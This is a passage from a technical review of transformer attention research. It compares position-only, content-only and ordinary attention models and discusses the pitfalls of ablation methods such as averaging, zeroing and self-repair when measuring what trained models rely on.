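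They then removed the restriction, added a little random noise to all the weights, including those they had held at zero, and trained the whole network for another 100 passes through the data. If only one solution were stable in the unrestricted network, one model should have drifted towards the other's solution, but neither did. The positional model's weights had moved a distance of about 159 from their starting values during the original training, and they moved 0.61 in the further training. For the semantic model, the distances were 164 and 0.46. Accuracy rose slightly and the attention patterns stayed the same.

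This is direct evidence that showing a solution can solve a task doesn't establish that a transformer relies on it. Once the restriction is removed, both networks are unrestricted transformers with the same architecture, the same data and nearly the same accuracy. Position-only and content-only models can both solve the task, but one of these networks computes its attention scores from content and the other from position. The ordinary architecture can implement either solution, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why each network uses one rather than the other.

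However, the loss was already close to zero when the further training began, so the gradients were small, and the weights might have moved further over a much longer run. Cui and colleagues describe the two solutions as local minima or close to them. Both runs also began at a restricted solution, so they don't show how often an ordinary run from random weights would reach each solution.

### How often each solution appears

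Finding out which solution an unrestricted transformer learns requires training many models that differ only in their random starting weights and counting how many learn each solution. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) did this for a question about depth in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. One attention layer is enough to sort a list of distinct numbers, so they trained transformers with two layers and tested whether the models used both.

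One hundred models were trained to sort 16 distinct integers between 1 and 128, and all of them sorted lists of the training length with essentially no errors. After the second attention layer was removed from each model, some kept their full accuracy and the rest fell to almost zero. With the usual starting weights, 26% of the models needed the second layer.

We can't tell from a one-layer model's success which group a particular two-layer model belongs to, because the one-layer result is the same for all 100. In terms of the earlier calculation, $q$ is 1, and the probability that a given model doesn't need its second layer stays at 74%. Similarly, when the outcome varies with the starting weights, we expect that the success of a position-only or content-only model won't show which solution a particular unrestricted model learned.

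Gatmiry and colleagues could also control the outcome by changing the scale of the starting weights, which was originally 0.01 in both layers. When they raised the second layer's scale to 0.013, every model depended on the second layer. When they raised the first layer's to 0.012 instead, none did. They suggest that the layer with larger starting weights gets larger gradients and develops first, so if the first layer solves the task, nothing pushes the second to become useful. This is what happened to the marker in the toy example above.

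Task difficulty and model size also mattered. Almost no models used the second layer when the numbers went up to 64, but most did when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, the share that used it fell from 100% with 32-dimensional vectors to zero with 80-dimensional vectors. Typical reliance could therefore be quite different in a network slightly wider than the one researchers measured.

The two groups also differed on unusual inputs. Models that didn't need the second layer failed on runs of consecutive integers, which are rare in random lists of 16 numbers, and on longer lists, where small gaps are common. Models that used both layers handled these cases. When Gatmiry and colleagues changed the task to finding the minimum, the models that used one layer did better on longer lists. Two solutions that look equally accurate in training can therefore behave very differently on other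 inputs, and the simpler one doesn't always generalize better.

Larger models also provide some evidence about position and content. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) compares 665-million-parameter language models that have the same training settings but different attention. In a standard version, every layer has rotary encodings. In another, most layers attend only to nearby tokens and a few global layers attend to everything. The study classifies how each model retrieves information from its context and computes the ratio of positional to content-based retrieval.

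| Model | Ratio, trained on 16K-token sequences | Ratio, trained on 32K-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encodings, full attention | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Rotary encodings, mostly local attention | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Mostly local attention, no encodings in global layers | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Removing the position encodings from the global layers roughly halved the ratio, while local attention alone left it unchanged or raised it. Removing these encodings partially imposes the content-only restriction, and it changed the mechanism the model learned. So if the model without global encodings retrieved information well, we would learn little about how the fully rotary model retrieves the same information.

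Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, distinguish two reasons why one mechanism can replace another. They studied small transformers that adapt to the statistics of their input, and found four phases separated by sharp boundaries. They trace one boundary to a race between parts of the network, won by the part that learns faster, and another to a limit on what the network can represent. A restriction on the attention scores can affect both, because it removes one of the competing parts and may force the network to represent the answer differently.

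### Position-only models on arithmetic tasks

Back de Luca and colleagues trained position-only and ordinary transformers from random weights on five tasks. Given a list of eight numbers between −2 and 2, the model had to output the running sum, the running minimum, the running median, the sorted list, or the largest sum of any unbroken stretch so far. Both kinds of model had the same number of layers and width. On new lists of numbers in the same range, both kinds' error fell steadily as the training set grew from 5,000 to 50,000 examples.

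The difference appeared when the numbers were larger than in training. This table gives the median squared error on three of the tasks, adjusted for the size of the numbers. The last column gives the error after retraining only the value matrices on lists from the larger range.

| Task | Attention | Training range | Ten times the range | After retraining values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | Position-only | 0.0000061 | 0.0013 | 0.000013 |
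| Running sum | Ordinary | 0.0000052 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| Running minimum | Position-only | 0.000010 | 0.00039 | 0.000022 |
| Running minimum | Ordinary | 0.0000017 | 0.14 | 0.040 |
| Sorting | Position-only | 0.00012 | 0.00074 | 0.00012 |
| Sorting | Ordinary | 0.00091 | 0.52 | 0.069 |

In the training range, the ordinary model was slightly better than the position-only model on the running sum and clearly better on the running minimum. At ten times that range, its error was several hundred times larger than the position-only model's on all three tasks. The two models evidently compute different functions there, but this doesn't show that the ordinary model had learned to choose tokens by their content.

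A scaling argument explains much of the gap without assuming anything about what the ordinary model learned. If we multiply every number in a list by ten, the correct answer to each of the five tasks is also ten times larger. A position-only model scales in the same way if its MLPs use ReLU and have no bias terms, because its attention weights are constants and $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. So if it is accurate between −2 and 2, it is proportionally as accurate between −20 and 20. With biases this holds only approximately, but a large part of the model's stability still comes from the restriction itself.

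An ordinary model has no such guarantee, even if its solution is almost entirely positional. Suppose the correct position has a lead of 5 in the attention scores, and the scores also contain a small content term, 0.05 times the product of the two tokens' numbers. This term is at most 0.2 in the training range, so removing it would barely reduce the training loss. At ten times the range, it can reach 20 and exceed the positional lead. The model would then fail badly on large numbers even though it had relied on position throughout training.

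The one-layer content solution described earlier doesn't seem to explain the failure on the running minimum either, because that solution's attention becomes more accurate as the numbers get further apart. The trained model was either using a different solution, or its later computations couldn't handle the larger values.

Back de Luca and colleagues also tested variants of the design on the running sum and sorting. One variant had position-only scores but also added the positional encodings to the input, so the encodings reached the values and MLPs. They attribute the stability to a combination of choices, including basing the scores only on the encodings and keeping the encodings out of the values. This fits the scaling argument, because encodings in the values are constants that don't grow with the numbers. A model can therefore be unstable for reasons unrelated to its scores.

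Retraining the value matrices provides somewhat better evidence that the ordinary model's scores were involved. It restored the position-only model to near its original accuracy, but the ordinary model's error remained far higher than before. So the ordinary model's problem was at least partly outside its value matrices, in the scores, the MLPs or both. Back de Luca and colleagues suggest a more general explanation called algorithmic alignment, the hypothesis that a network generalises better when its structure matches that of the task. None of these results identifies the signal that the ordinary model used within the training range.

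In another experiment, the model received eight labelled numbers, some misleading labels, and a text request, such as one for the minimum of four named categories. The position-only model did better than the ordinary one when the labels and the number range were new, even though the task appears to require matching labels by content. With such a short list, fixed attention can bring the labels and the request together for the MLPs to compare, so the position-only model's success doesn't show how the ordinary model found the relevant numbers.

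### When a restricted model can't find the solution

A restricted model can also fail because of training. Position-only models needed more layers and more data than ordinary ones on k-hop induction heads, the symbol-following task described earlier. Because position-only attention can in principle simulate any such computation, Back de Luca and colleagues suspect that good weights exist but training has trouble finding them.

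The simulation theorem doesn't guarantee that the models trained on this task could solve it. The theorem requires messages to pass between positions in both directions, and these models had a causal mask, which blocks messages to earlier positions.

A solution that respects the mask still exists, because the task uses only five letters. Each position can keep a table of what followed each letter's latest occurrence. In successive layers, every position fills the gaps in its table from the tables 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 places back. These five layers cover 32 positions, enough for a sequence of 30 symbols, and the MLP can then look up the current letter in the table to complete one hop. For the next hop, the model repeats the process with the one-hop answers in place of the letters. Three hops take about 15 layers this way, though a cleverer method may need fewer.

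Depth alone could therefore explain much of the poor performance. When Back de Luca and colleagues varied the amount of data, they used eight layers, which is too few for this method. If a position-only transformer fails at eight layers, training may have missed weights that work, or no such weights may exist.

Their other evidence for a training problem is that repeated runs, all trained on the letters a to e, did poorly on sequences of the letters f to j. But letters that never appear in training keep their random initial embeddings, and the output layer never learns to produce them. The ordinary transformers also did poorly on this test, so it is weak evidence about position-only attention in particular.

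Restricting attention can raise or lower the amount of data a model needs. Back de Luca and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between training error and test error for position-only transformers. The corresponding bound for ordinary attention has an extra factor that depends on the size of the query and key matrices and grows exponentially with the number of layers. Position-only attention may therefore need less data at equal depth. But the bound also grows with depth in other ways, so the advantage can disappear on a task where the position-only model needs many more layers. These are worst-case bounds, and in the k-hop results the restricted model needed more data in practice.

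Starting training at or near a known solution can help show whether an architecture lacks a solution or training just has trouble finding it. Gelberg and colleagues did something like this when they removed the encodings from a partly trained decoder. For the k-hop task, a researcher could write the table-based solution into a position-only model with enough layers, then continue training. If the error stayed low, the architecture would have a stable solution, and any failure to learn the task from random weights at the same depth would be due to training.

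## Restricted attention in translation and language modelling

On natural language, a restricted model usually performs almost as well as an ordinary transformer. Whether restricted attention is sufficient is therefore a matter of degree, and we need to know how large the gap is, what causes it and which predictions it affects. We start with the experiments of Dong and colleagues, who built the Frozen-QK and MixiT models described earlier, because these experiments cover both language modelling and tasks that isolate a single skill.

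### Frozen weights and random mixing

Dong and colleagues began with Llama, a widely used decoder design with rotary encodings. Besides Frozen-QK and MixiT, they made a third variant, Frozen-MLP, which keeps the MLP weights at their random starting values. MixiT has a separate random table for each head. It has no queries or keys to rotate, so it gets positional information from a learned vector added to each token at the input. The remaining weights in each variant train normally.

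Only MixiT tests position against content, because Frozen-QK's attention scores still depend on content. When Frozen-QK solved the retrieval task, one head attended to the previous token, and a head in the next layer used that information to find the value that had followed the queried key. This arrangement, called an induction head, matches content even though the matrices that do the matching are random.

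Dong and colleagues trained language models on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and on about a million educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) for 40,000 steps, using sequences of 256 tokens. For each architecture, they tried models with 8 or 12 layers and a width of 512 or 1,024. The best MixiT had 12 layers and a width of 512, or about 45 million parameters excluding embeddings. They report log perplexity, the average loss per token. The table also gives perplexity, calculated assuming natural logarithms.

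| Model | WikiText-103, log perplexity | WikiText-103, perplexity | FineWeb-Edu, log perplexity | FineWeb-Edu, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.78 | 16 | 3.05 | 21 |
| Frozen-QK | 3.07 | 22 | 3.16 | 24 |
| MixiT | 3.73 | 42 | 4.08 | 59 |

Log perplexity understates the gap between MixiT and the ordinary model. On FineWeb-Edu, MixiT's log perplexity is a third higher, but its perplexity is 2.8 times as high. Frozen-QK comes close to the ordinary model, but its attention scores depend on content, so its result doesn't show that a language model can do without content-based scores.

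The other tasks separate the models more sharply:

| Task | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| k-hop induction heads, up to 16 hops | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |

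MixiT fails completely at retrieval. The number of pairs is uniformly distributed from 1 to 30, so a model that ignored the query and picked one of the listed values at random would be right about 13% of the time. Frozen-MLP reaches 100% on retrieval and 99.89% on the k-hop task.

The models ranked differently on memorization, where small two-layer versions had to learn 262,144 random associations. The ordinary model learned all of them, Frozen-QK 69%, MixiT 67% and Frozen-MLP only 19%. The MLPs therefore seem to store most of the associations, and removing content from the attention scores reduced the number learned only slightly more than freezing the queries and keys did. But the ordinary model stored far more than Frozen-QK with only 9% more trainable parameters, so its learned scores evidently helped it memorize, even though a larger MixiT can reach 100% without them.

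Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT to test whether a task requires in-context reasoning, such as retrieving a specific detail from the input. If MixiT succeeds, the task can be solved without content-dependent scores. Failure is harder to interpret, because MixiT can't learn even a positional pattern. On ten-digit addition, a MixiT with 16 heads got 34.70%, while the best version, with 64 heads, got 100%. A researcher who stopped at 16 heads might have wrongly concluded that addition requires content-dependent scores.

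The MixiT paper attributes the model's failure at retrieval to its attention being a linear function of the input, which prevents it from forming an induction head. But the MLPs are nonlinear, so a position-only network can compare tokens there instead. Thirty pairs should also fit easily into the models' 1,024-dimensional vectors. The failure may therefore be due as much to the random mixing or the training as to any limit on what position-only attention can represent.

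### Random tables and learned tables

MixiT imposes two restrictions at once: its scores can't depend on content, and training can't improve them. Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizer*, had already tested the two separately. Their Random Synthesizer replaces the scores in each head with a table that has one number for every pair of positions. The numbers start out random but training adjusts them, so this is position-only attention in the full sense. A second version keeps the table fixed. (A third, the Dense Synthesizer, computes scores from the content of the receiving token, so it isn't position-only.)

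The next table compares the models on the One Billion Word benchmark for language modelling and on English-to-German translation. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much it overlaps with a human one. The translation models kept ordinary cross-attention from the decoder to the source sentence.

| Self-attention | Language model parameters | Perplexity | Translation BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
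| Ordinary | 70 million | 38.21 | 27.67 |
| Learned table | 58 million | 40.60 | 27.27 |
| Fixed random table | 53 million | 50.52 | 23.89 |

In log perplexity, the fixed table is 0.28 worse than ordinary attention and the learned table is 0.06 worse, so learning a positional pattern removes almost four fifths of the gap. For the same reason, MixiT's large gap probably overstates the harm from losing content, though we can't say by how much. The One Billion Word benchmark consists of separate sentences in random order, so a model has little earlier text to retrieve from. Letting attention scores depend on content may therefore matter less there than in MixiT's longer passages.

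The same result appears in a bidirectional model. In *FNet*, Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) replaced the self-attention in BERT with a Fourier transform, which mixes tokens using fixed coefficients set by their positions. On GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, BERT averaged 83.3 and FNet 76.7. A version with learned mixing tables averaged 77.0, and one with fixed random tables averaged 56.6. So a good positional pattern accounts for most of the difference between random mixing and BERT.

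### Translation with fixed patterns

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) replaces learned self-attention weights with fixed ones. Each head's weights follow a bell curve centred on the token itself or one of its immediate neighbours. BLEU rose slightly on a small English-to-German dataset, from 30.0 to 30.3, but fell from 40.3 to 39.1 on a much larger English-to-French one.

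These models can still choose source words by content because they have ordinary cross-attention. When You and colleagues fixed cross-attention as well, BLEU fell to 21.1 on the German data and 35.6 on the French. Schmidt and Di Gangi later found a similar problem with rPosNet. The near-match therefore holds only when cross-attention is left ordinary, and a translation model with no content-dependent scores is much worse.

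On English-to-Romanian translation, a model with no self-attention scored 27.0, compared with 33.0 for the ordinary model and 32.9 for the one with fixed attention patterns. Self-attention added 6 points, and the fixed patterns provided 5.9 of them. Comparing these gains is more meaningful than comparing 32.9 with 33.0, because most of the score doesn't depend on self-attention.

You et al. suspected that the MLPs were compensating for the fixed attention, so they trained both kinds of model without MLPs. With four encoder layers and four decoder layers, removing the MLPs lowered the ordinary model's score by 1.8 BLEU and the fixed-pattern model's by 3.2. The restricted model therefore depends more on its MLPs, which suggests that it divides the work between attention and MLPs differently from the ordinary model, even though the two score almost the same when both have MLPs.

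*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) restricted attention only in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Seven of the eight heads in each layer had fixed patterns, such as "previous token" or "next token", and the eighth remained learnable. On German-to-English translation with six decoder layers, this model scored 30.61 BLEU and the ordinary model 30.99, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a single decoder layer, the scores were 28.61 and 29.31, a significant difference. Raganato and colleagues suggest that a deeper decoder can make up for what the encoder lacks. With six decoder layers, fixing the eighth head too barely changed the score, which was 30.56.

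The fixed patterns were clearly better when data were scarce. On Vietnamese-to-English translation, with 133,000 training sentences, the encoder with all eight heads fixed reached 28.97 BLEU, while the ordinary one reached only 26.15. If the ordinary model had learned equally good positional patterns, we would expect it to do about as well. The gap suggests that it had learned either a worse version of those patterns or something else. A restricted model that beats the ordinary one is therefore a useful design but a poor guide to how the ordinary one works.

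### What an average can hide

Most of these studies report one number averaged over many tokens or tasks. If tokens of type $t$ make up a share $f_t$ of the text, and the restriction raises the loss on them by $\Delta_t$, the gap in log perplexity is

$$\Delta = \sum_t f_t\, \Delta_t$$

Suppose 5% of tokens can be predicted well only by finding something earlier in the text, such as a surname. The ordinary model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 in these cases and the restricted model gives it 0.1, so the restricted model's loss is higher by $\ln 8$, or 2.08. If the two models are equally good on everything else, the average gap is only 0.10. That would raise a perplexity of 20 to about 22, so a near-total failure at retrieval would look like a small loss of general quality.

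Tay and colleagues found a gap of about this size when they trained models to fill in missing words in web text. Log perplexity was 1.865 with ordinary attention and 1.972 with learned tables. They also tested both kinds of model on GLUE, where the average fell from 83.5 to 75.1. Here are some of the individual tasks, alongside the results for BERT and FNet, rounded to whole numbers:

| GLUE task | Ordinary (Tay and colleagues) | Learned table | BERT | FNet |
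|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence (SST-2) | 92 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 92 | 88 | 91 | 80 |
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | 85 | 78 | 84 | 72 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 89 | 74 | 89 | 79 |
| Entailment, small dataset (RTE) | 77 | 59 | 69 | 63 |

The restricted models do about as well as the ordinary ones on sentiment, but much worse on most tasks that involve two sentences. Tay and colleagues say this is because the encoder receives both sentences as one sequence, so self-attention has to relate them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the learned-table model's score also fell from 53 to 41 on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a single sentence is grammatical.

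Lee-Thorp and colleagues report that FNet reaches 92% of BERT's accuracy, but this figure includes points that a model can get without combining any tokens. Their version with no token mixing averaged 49.3 on the tasks where training didn't fail. On those tasks, FNet recovers about 81% of the difference between that version and BERT.

For language models, splitting the results by token is more informative. *Zoology* (2023) compares ordinary attention with gated convolutions, which mix tokens using learned positional filters and multiply the results by values computed from content. The models had 70 million to 360 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. The study isolated tokens that seem to require associative recall, such as "Rice" after "Tim" when the full name has already appeared. These tokens accounted for 82% of the average quality gap between attention and gated convolutions,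 and there was no gap on the other tokens.

This split is approximate, since nobody can be certain which words in real text require recall. Gated convolutions aren't position-only either, because their gates depend on content, much as in rPosNet. Still, the result shows that a deficit in one skill can appear as a modest difference in average loss. It's also a reason to be cautious about synthetic tests, because earlier work had shown that gated convolutions could solve an artificial version of associative recall perfectly.

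A failure at retrieval is unlikely to explain all of MixiT's deficit, which is 1.03 in log perplexity on FineWeb-Edu. If only 5% of tokens were responsible, the loss on each would have to rise by about 20. Even a rise of 5, enough to reduce a probability of 0.8 to 0.005, would have to affect a fifth of all tokens. MixiT is probably also worse at many ordinary predictions, which fits the evidence that fixed random tables are poor positional patterns.

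Whether a weakness shows up also depends on how the results are split. Weiqiu You and colleagues found that the BLEU gap between ordinary and fixed self-attention was roughly the same for short and long sentences. But when they tested whether the models preferred translations in which the verb agreed with its subject, the gap grew with the distance between the two words. The overall accuracies on this test, 87.5% for the ordinary model and 85.8% for the fixed-pattern one, gave little sign of this.

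Since 2021, researchers have focused more on which skills need attention scores that depend on content. *Zoology* studies this for tokens, and Dong and colleagues study it for tasks. In 2025, Xue and colleagues returned to language models whose attention scores don't depend on the text.

### Matching depth, size and training

A small gap, like an outright success, is easier to interpret if the two models have the same depth. Parameter counts are harder to match because a learned table has one number per head for every pair of positions, so its size depends on the sequence length. In Tay and colleagues' One Billion Word experiment, the learned-table model was smaller than the ordinary one, which may account for part of its deficit. In their web text experiment, it was larger, with 254 million parameters against 223 million, so the extra capacity may have narrowed the gap. FNet had 83 million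 parameters and BERT had 112 million.

MixiT also trained faster on FineWeb-Edu, processing 1,349 sequences per second to the ordinary model's 1,023, so it could have taken about a third more steps in the same time. Comparing the models after equal training time is fair when deciding which to use in practice. To find out what content contributes to the scores, it makes more sense to train both on the same data for the same number of steps and check that both have finished improving.

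Some of the gap may also come from unstable training. When Lee-Thorp and colleagues enlarged the encoder with learned mixing tables, its GLUE average fell from 77.0 to 59.8 because training became unstable. The gap between BERT and FNet was 6.6 points in the smaller models but 2.8 in the larger ones, which they attribute partly to BERT being less stable than FNet at the larger size. Neither change is strong evidence of how useful content is.

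One of Tay and colleagues' results shows roughly how large such training effects can be. They trained a model whose attention scores are a learned mixture of the ordinary scores and a positional table. This model can reproduce the ordinary transformer exactly by giving the table no weight, yet its perplexity on the One Billion Word benchmark was 40.05, 1.84 worse than the ordinary model's. The position-only model's perplexity was 2.39 worse. Most of the position-only model's small gap could therefore be due to training, so the experiment doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much using content in the scores helped.

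### What a near-match supports

If a Transformer with position-only attention nearly matches an ordinary one in a fair comparison, then much of the average score doesn't require content-based attention. There is good evidence for this in translation self-attention, because several kinds of positional pattern worked on several language pairs.

A near-match doesn't show that the ordinary model ignores content. In the example with 5% retrieval tokens, the ordinary model uses content heavily on those tokens, and the restricted model still comes close on average. $q$ in the earlier calculation is therefore high, because we would expect a near-match whether or not the ordinary model's scores depend on content.

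You et al. examined an ordinary translation model and found that most of its heads attended most strongly to tokens close to the current one. This is consistent with heads choosing tokens by position, but they averaged the distance over the whole dataset, so a head that chose the most relevant of three neighbouring words by content would also appear local. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the ordinary model's attention scores, for example by replacing its attention with constant weights after training.

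## Measuring what the trained unrestricted model uses

A researcher has to test an ordinary transformer itself to find out whether it relies on position or content. They can remove one signal from the attention scores and see whether the output changes, rearrange the tokens and see whether the attention moves with them, or put the two signals in conflict and see which one the output follows. Removal is the weakest test because the output can change, or stay the same, for reasons that have little to do with the signal. Putting the signals in conflict is the strongest because each one then predicts a different answer.

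### Removing one term of the scores

With additive positional encodings, the attention score in the first layer is a sum of four terms, so a researcher can compute them separately and leave one out. The change should affect only the queries and keys. Deleting the positional encodings from the input would also remove them from the values and the residual path, so the test would no longer isolate the effect of the attention scores.

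Removing either position or content from the queries and keys removes three of the four terms, including both cross terms, so the effect of the cross terms is counted twice. Suppose the correct token leads the others by 7 points: 2 from the content-to-content term, 2 from the position-to-position term and 3 from the cross terms. Removing either signal cuts the lead to 2, so each appears to account for 5 of the 7 points. It's clearer to remove the content-to-content term, the position-to-position term and the cross terms one at a time and report all three results.

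Part of a cross term may not depend on content at all. Write $\bar c$ for the average embedding. The content-to-position term then includes $\bar c M p_j^\top$, which is the same whatever the receiving word is. A head in which every word attends to the first position can work this way. If a researcher sets the embeddings in the queries to zero, this positional rule disappears, and they may mistake the damage for reliance on content. Replacing the embeddings with $\bar c$ preserves the rule. (For the keys, the choice makes no difference in the first layer, because an average key adds the same amount to every score in a row and the softmax ignores it.)

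With rotary encodings there are no separate terms to remove. Take one pair of coordinates in the query and key, which rotates by an angle $\theta$ per token. If the query and key are at an angle $\phi$ before rotation, the pair adds $A\cos(\phi + \theta\Delta)$ to the score at distance $\Delta$. Suppose that $A$ is 4, that $\theta$ is a quarter turn, and that $\phi$ is 0 for the word "dog" and half a turn for "man":

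| Word | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| man | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching off the rotation to remove position gives every token the score it would have at distance 0. "Dog" would always get 4 and "man" −4, although the trained head scores "man" higher at distance 2. Averaging the scores over distances removes the whole pattern, and so does averaging over words. The head's scores therefore depend entirely on the combination of word and distance, and calling the head positional or content-based would be wrong. For a real head, a researcher can use the same averages to estimate how much of the score depends on distance, on the words and on their combination, and report the combination separately.

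### Replacing attention with its average

After the first layer, even additive encodings no longer allow an exact split. A cruder test that works at any depth is to fix each head's attention weights so that they can't vary with the input. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, did this to BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in two sizes each. They averaged each head's table of attention weights over a set of unlabelled texts and used that average for all inputs. They left the model's other weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on top for each of six language tasks. Scores fell by 8% on average, but only slightly when just half of the heads were fixed. Models that had scored higher to begin with lost more.

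The 8% understates the importance of attention, because the classifier can do fairly well without any. Hassid and colleagues also set RoBERTa's attention weights to zero, so no token received anything from the others. The last column below gives the loss from averaging as a share of the loss from zeroing, though these shares are rough where the scores are close together.

| Task | Original | Averaged attention | Zeroed attention | Share lost by averaging |
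|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 42% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 75% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 9% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0% |

Most of attention's contribution to inference seems to require weights that vary with the input, while hardly any of its contribution to finding names does.

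The classifier complicates this reading because it was trained after the replacement and could adapt to the altered vectors. The experiment therefore falls somewhere between an ablation and a retraining. The replacement did more damage on predicting masked words, the task these models had originally trained on, where log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, multiplying perplexity by roughly 3 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models had specialised in this task and so adapted less well to the change. As evidence, they point to ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA started at 3.51, compared with about 2 for the others, so it also had less room to get worse.

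Averaged weights can also reproduce a content rule if the content is always in the same place. About 40% of the heads put most of their weight on the marker that opens the text or the one that separates sentences. Hassid and colleagues fixed the separators' positions to make the averages meaningful. A head that finds a separator by its content then has much the same weights on every input, so replacing them with their average changes little. A content-based solution to the position-3 task would pass the test in the same way. The test therefore shows whether attention needs to vary from one input to the next, but not whether the scores come from position.

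### What to put in place of the removed signal

Zeroing attention tends to overstate how much a model relies on it. When RoBERTa had to find names, zeroing its attention lowered the score by 0.35, while averaging the attention lowered the score by only 0.03. Later layers adapt during training to constant features of the attention outputs, and zeroing removes these along with the information that varies between inputs. Setting the attention scores to zero instead of the weights makes the attention uniform, a pattern the head may also never produce in normal use.

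Replacing a head's attention weights with their averages causes a similar problem. If a head always puts all its weight on one of ten tokens, but on a different one each time, its average weight is 0.1 on each token. With the averages in place, the head outputs a blend of ten values, which the later layers have never received. Resampling instead replaces the head's output with its output from a run on unrelated text. That output is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong text.

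### Self-repair and backup signals

An ablation can also understate reliance, because other parts of the network may make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual heads. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without going through any later layer. Self-repair is then

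$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, if an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda resampled one head at a time in the language model Pythia-1B, across a million tokens of its training data. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, and also in heads from other model families. The repair was usually incomplete, and for the same head it varied widely from token to token, so a researcher can't correct the measured effect by adding a fixed amount. On some tokens, the correct logit rose after the ablation.

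Some of the repair comes from a rescaling step at the end of the network, which divides the final vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a useful head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger. If nothing else changes, the effect on the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

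Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. In one head of a smaller model, on the tokens where that head mattered most, $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with averaging and 100% with zeroing. In another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping, so zeroing can err in either direction.

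In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards having backups.

Later layers can also cancel a contribution in normal use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual path. In five of seven open model families, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The cancellation grew when the previous layer wrote more. If a layer always removes a fifth of what the previous layer wrote, ablating the previous layer also ends that cancellation, so the output changes by less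 than the ablated layer's direct effect would suggest. Under Rushing and Nanda's formula, the difference would count as self-repair, although no backup has taken over.

These studies ablated heads and layers, not one signal within a head's attention scores. But removing position from the scores changes the head's output, so the rest of the network will probably react in much the same way.

When two signals are redundant, removing only one doesn't show how much the model relies on it, even without self-repair. In the position-3 task, the model that used both signals equally still picked out the answer when it lost either one, but not when it lost both. So a researcher should remove position and content separately, then together. Removing a signal from all heads at once also helps, since otherwise a backup head may still be using it. But the more a researcher removes, the less the network's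 internal state resembles anything from training. Holding the later components at their normal outputs avoids self-repair, but it measures one part's direct contribution rather than what the whole model would do without that part.

### Testing whether attention moves with the tokens

Rearranging the tokens avoids some of these problems, because the model still receives complete tokens at ordinary positions. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define two kinds of behaviour this way. Let $s_i(x, j)$ be the score that the token at position $i$ gives to a vector $x$ at an earlier position $j$, and let $x_j$ be the vector that stands there before any rearrangement. On a given input, a head is positional if, for every permutation $\pi$ of the earlier tokens,

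$$s_i(x_{\pi(j)},\, j) = s_i(x_j,\, j)$$

and symbolic if

$$s_i(x_j,\, \pi(j)) = s_i(x_j,\, j)$$

When the tokens move, a positional head's scores stay with the positions (they are invariant), while a symbolic head's scores move with the tokens (they are equivariant). "Symbolic" therefore corresponds to what we have been calling content-based. A head can be both only if its scores for the earlier tokens are all equal, since the scores could then depend on neither the token nor the position. Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which the variance of the scores is at most the sum of the mean squared changes in the two tests.

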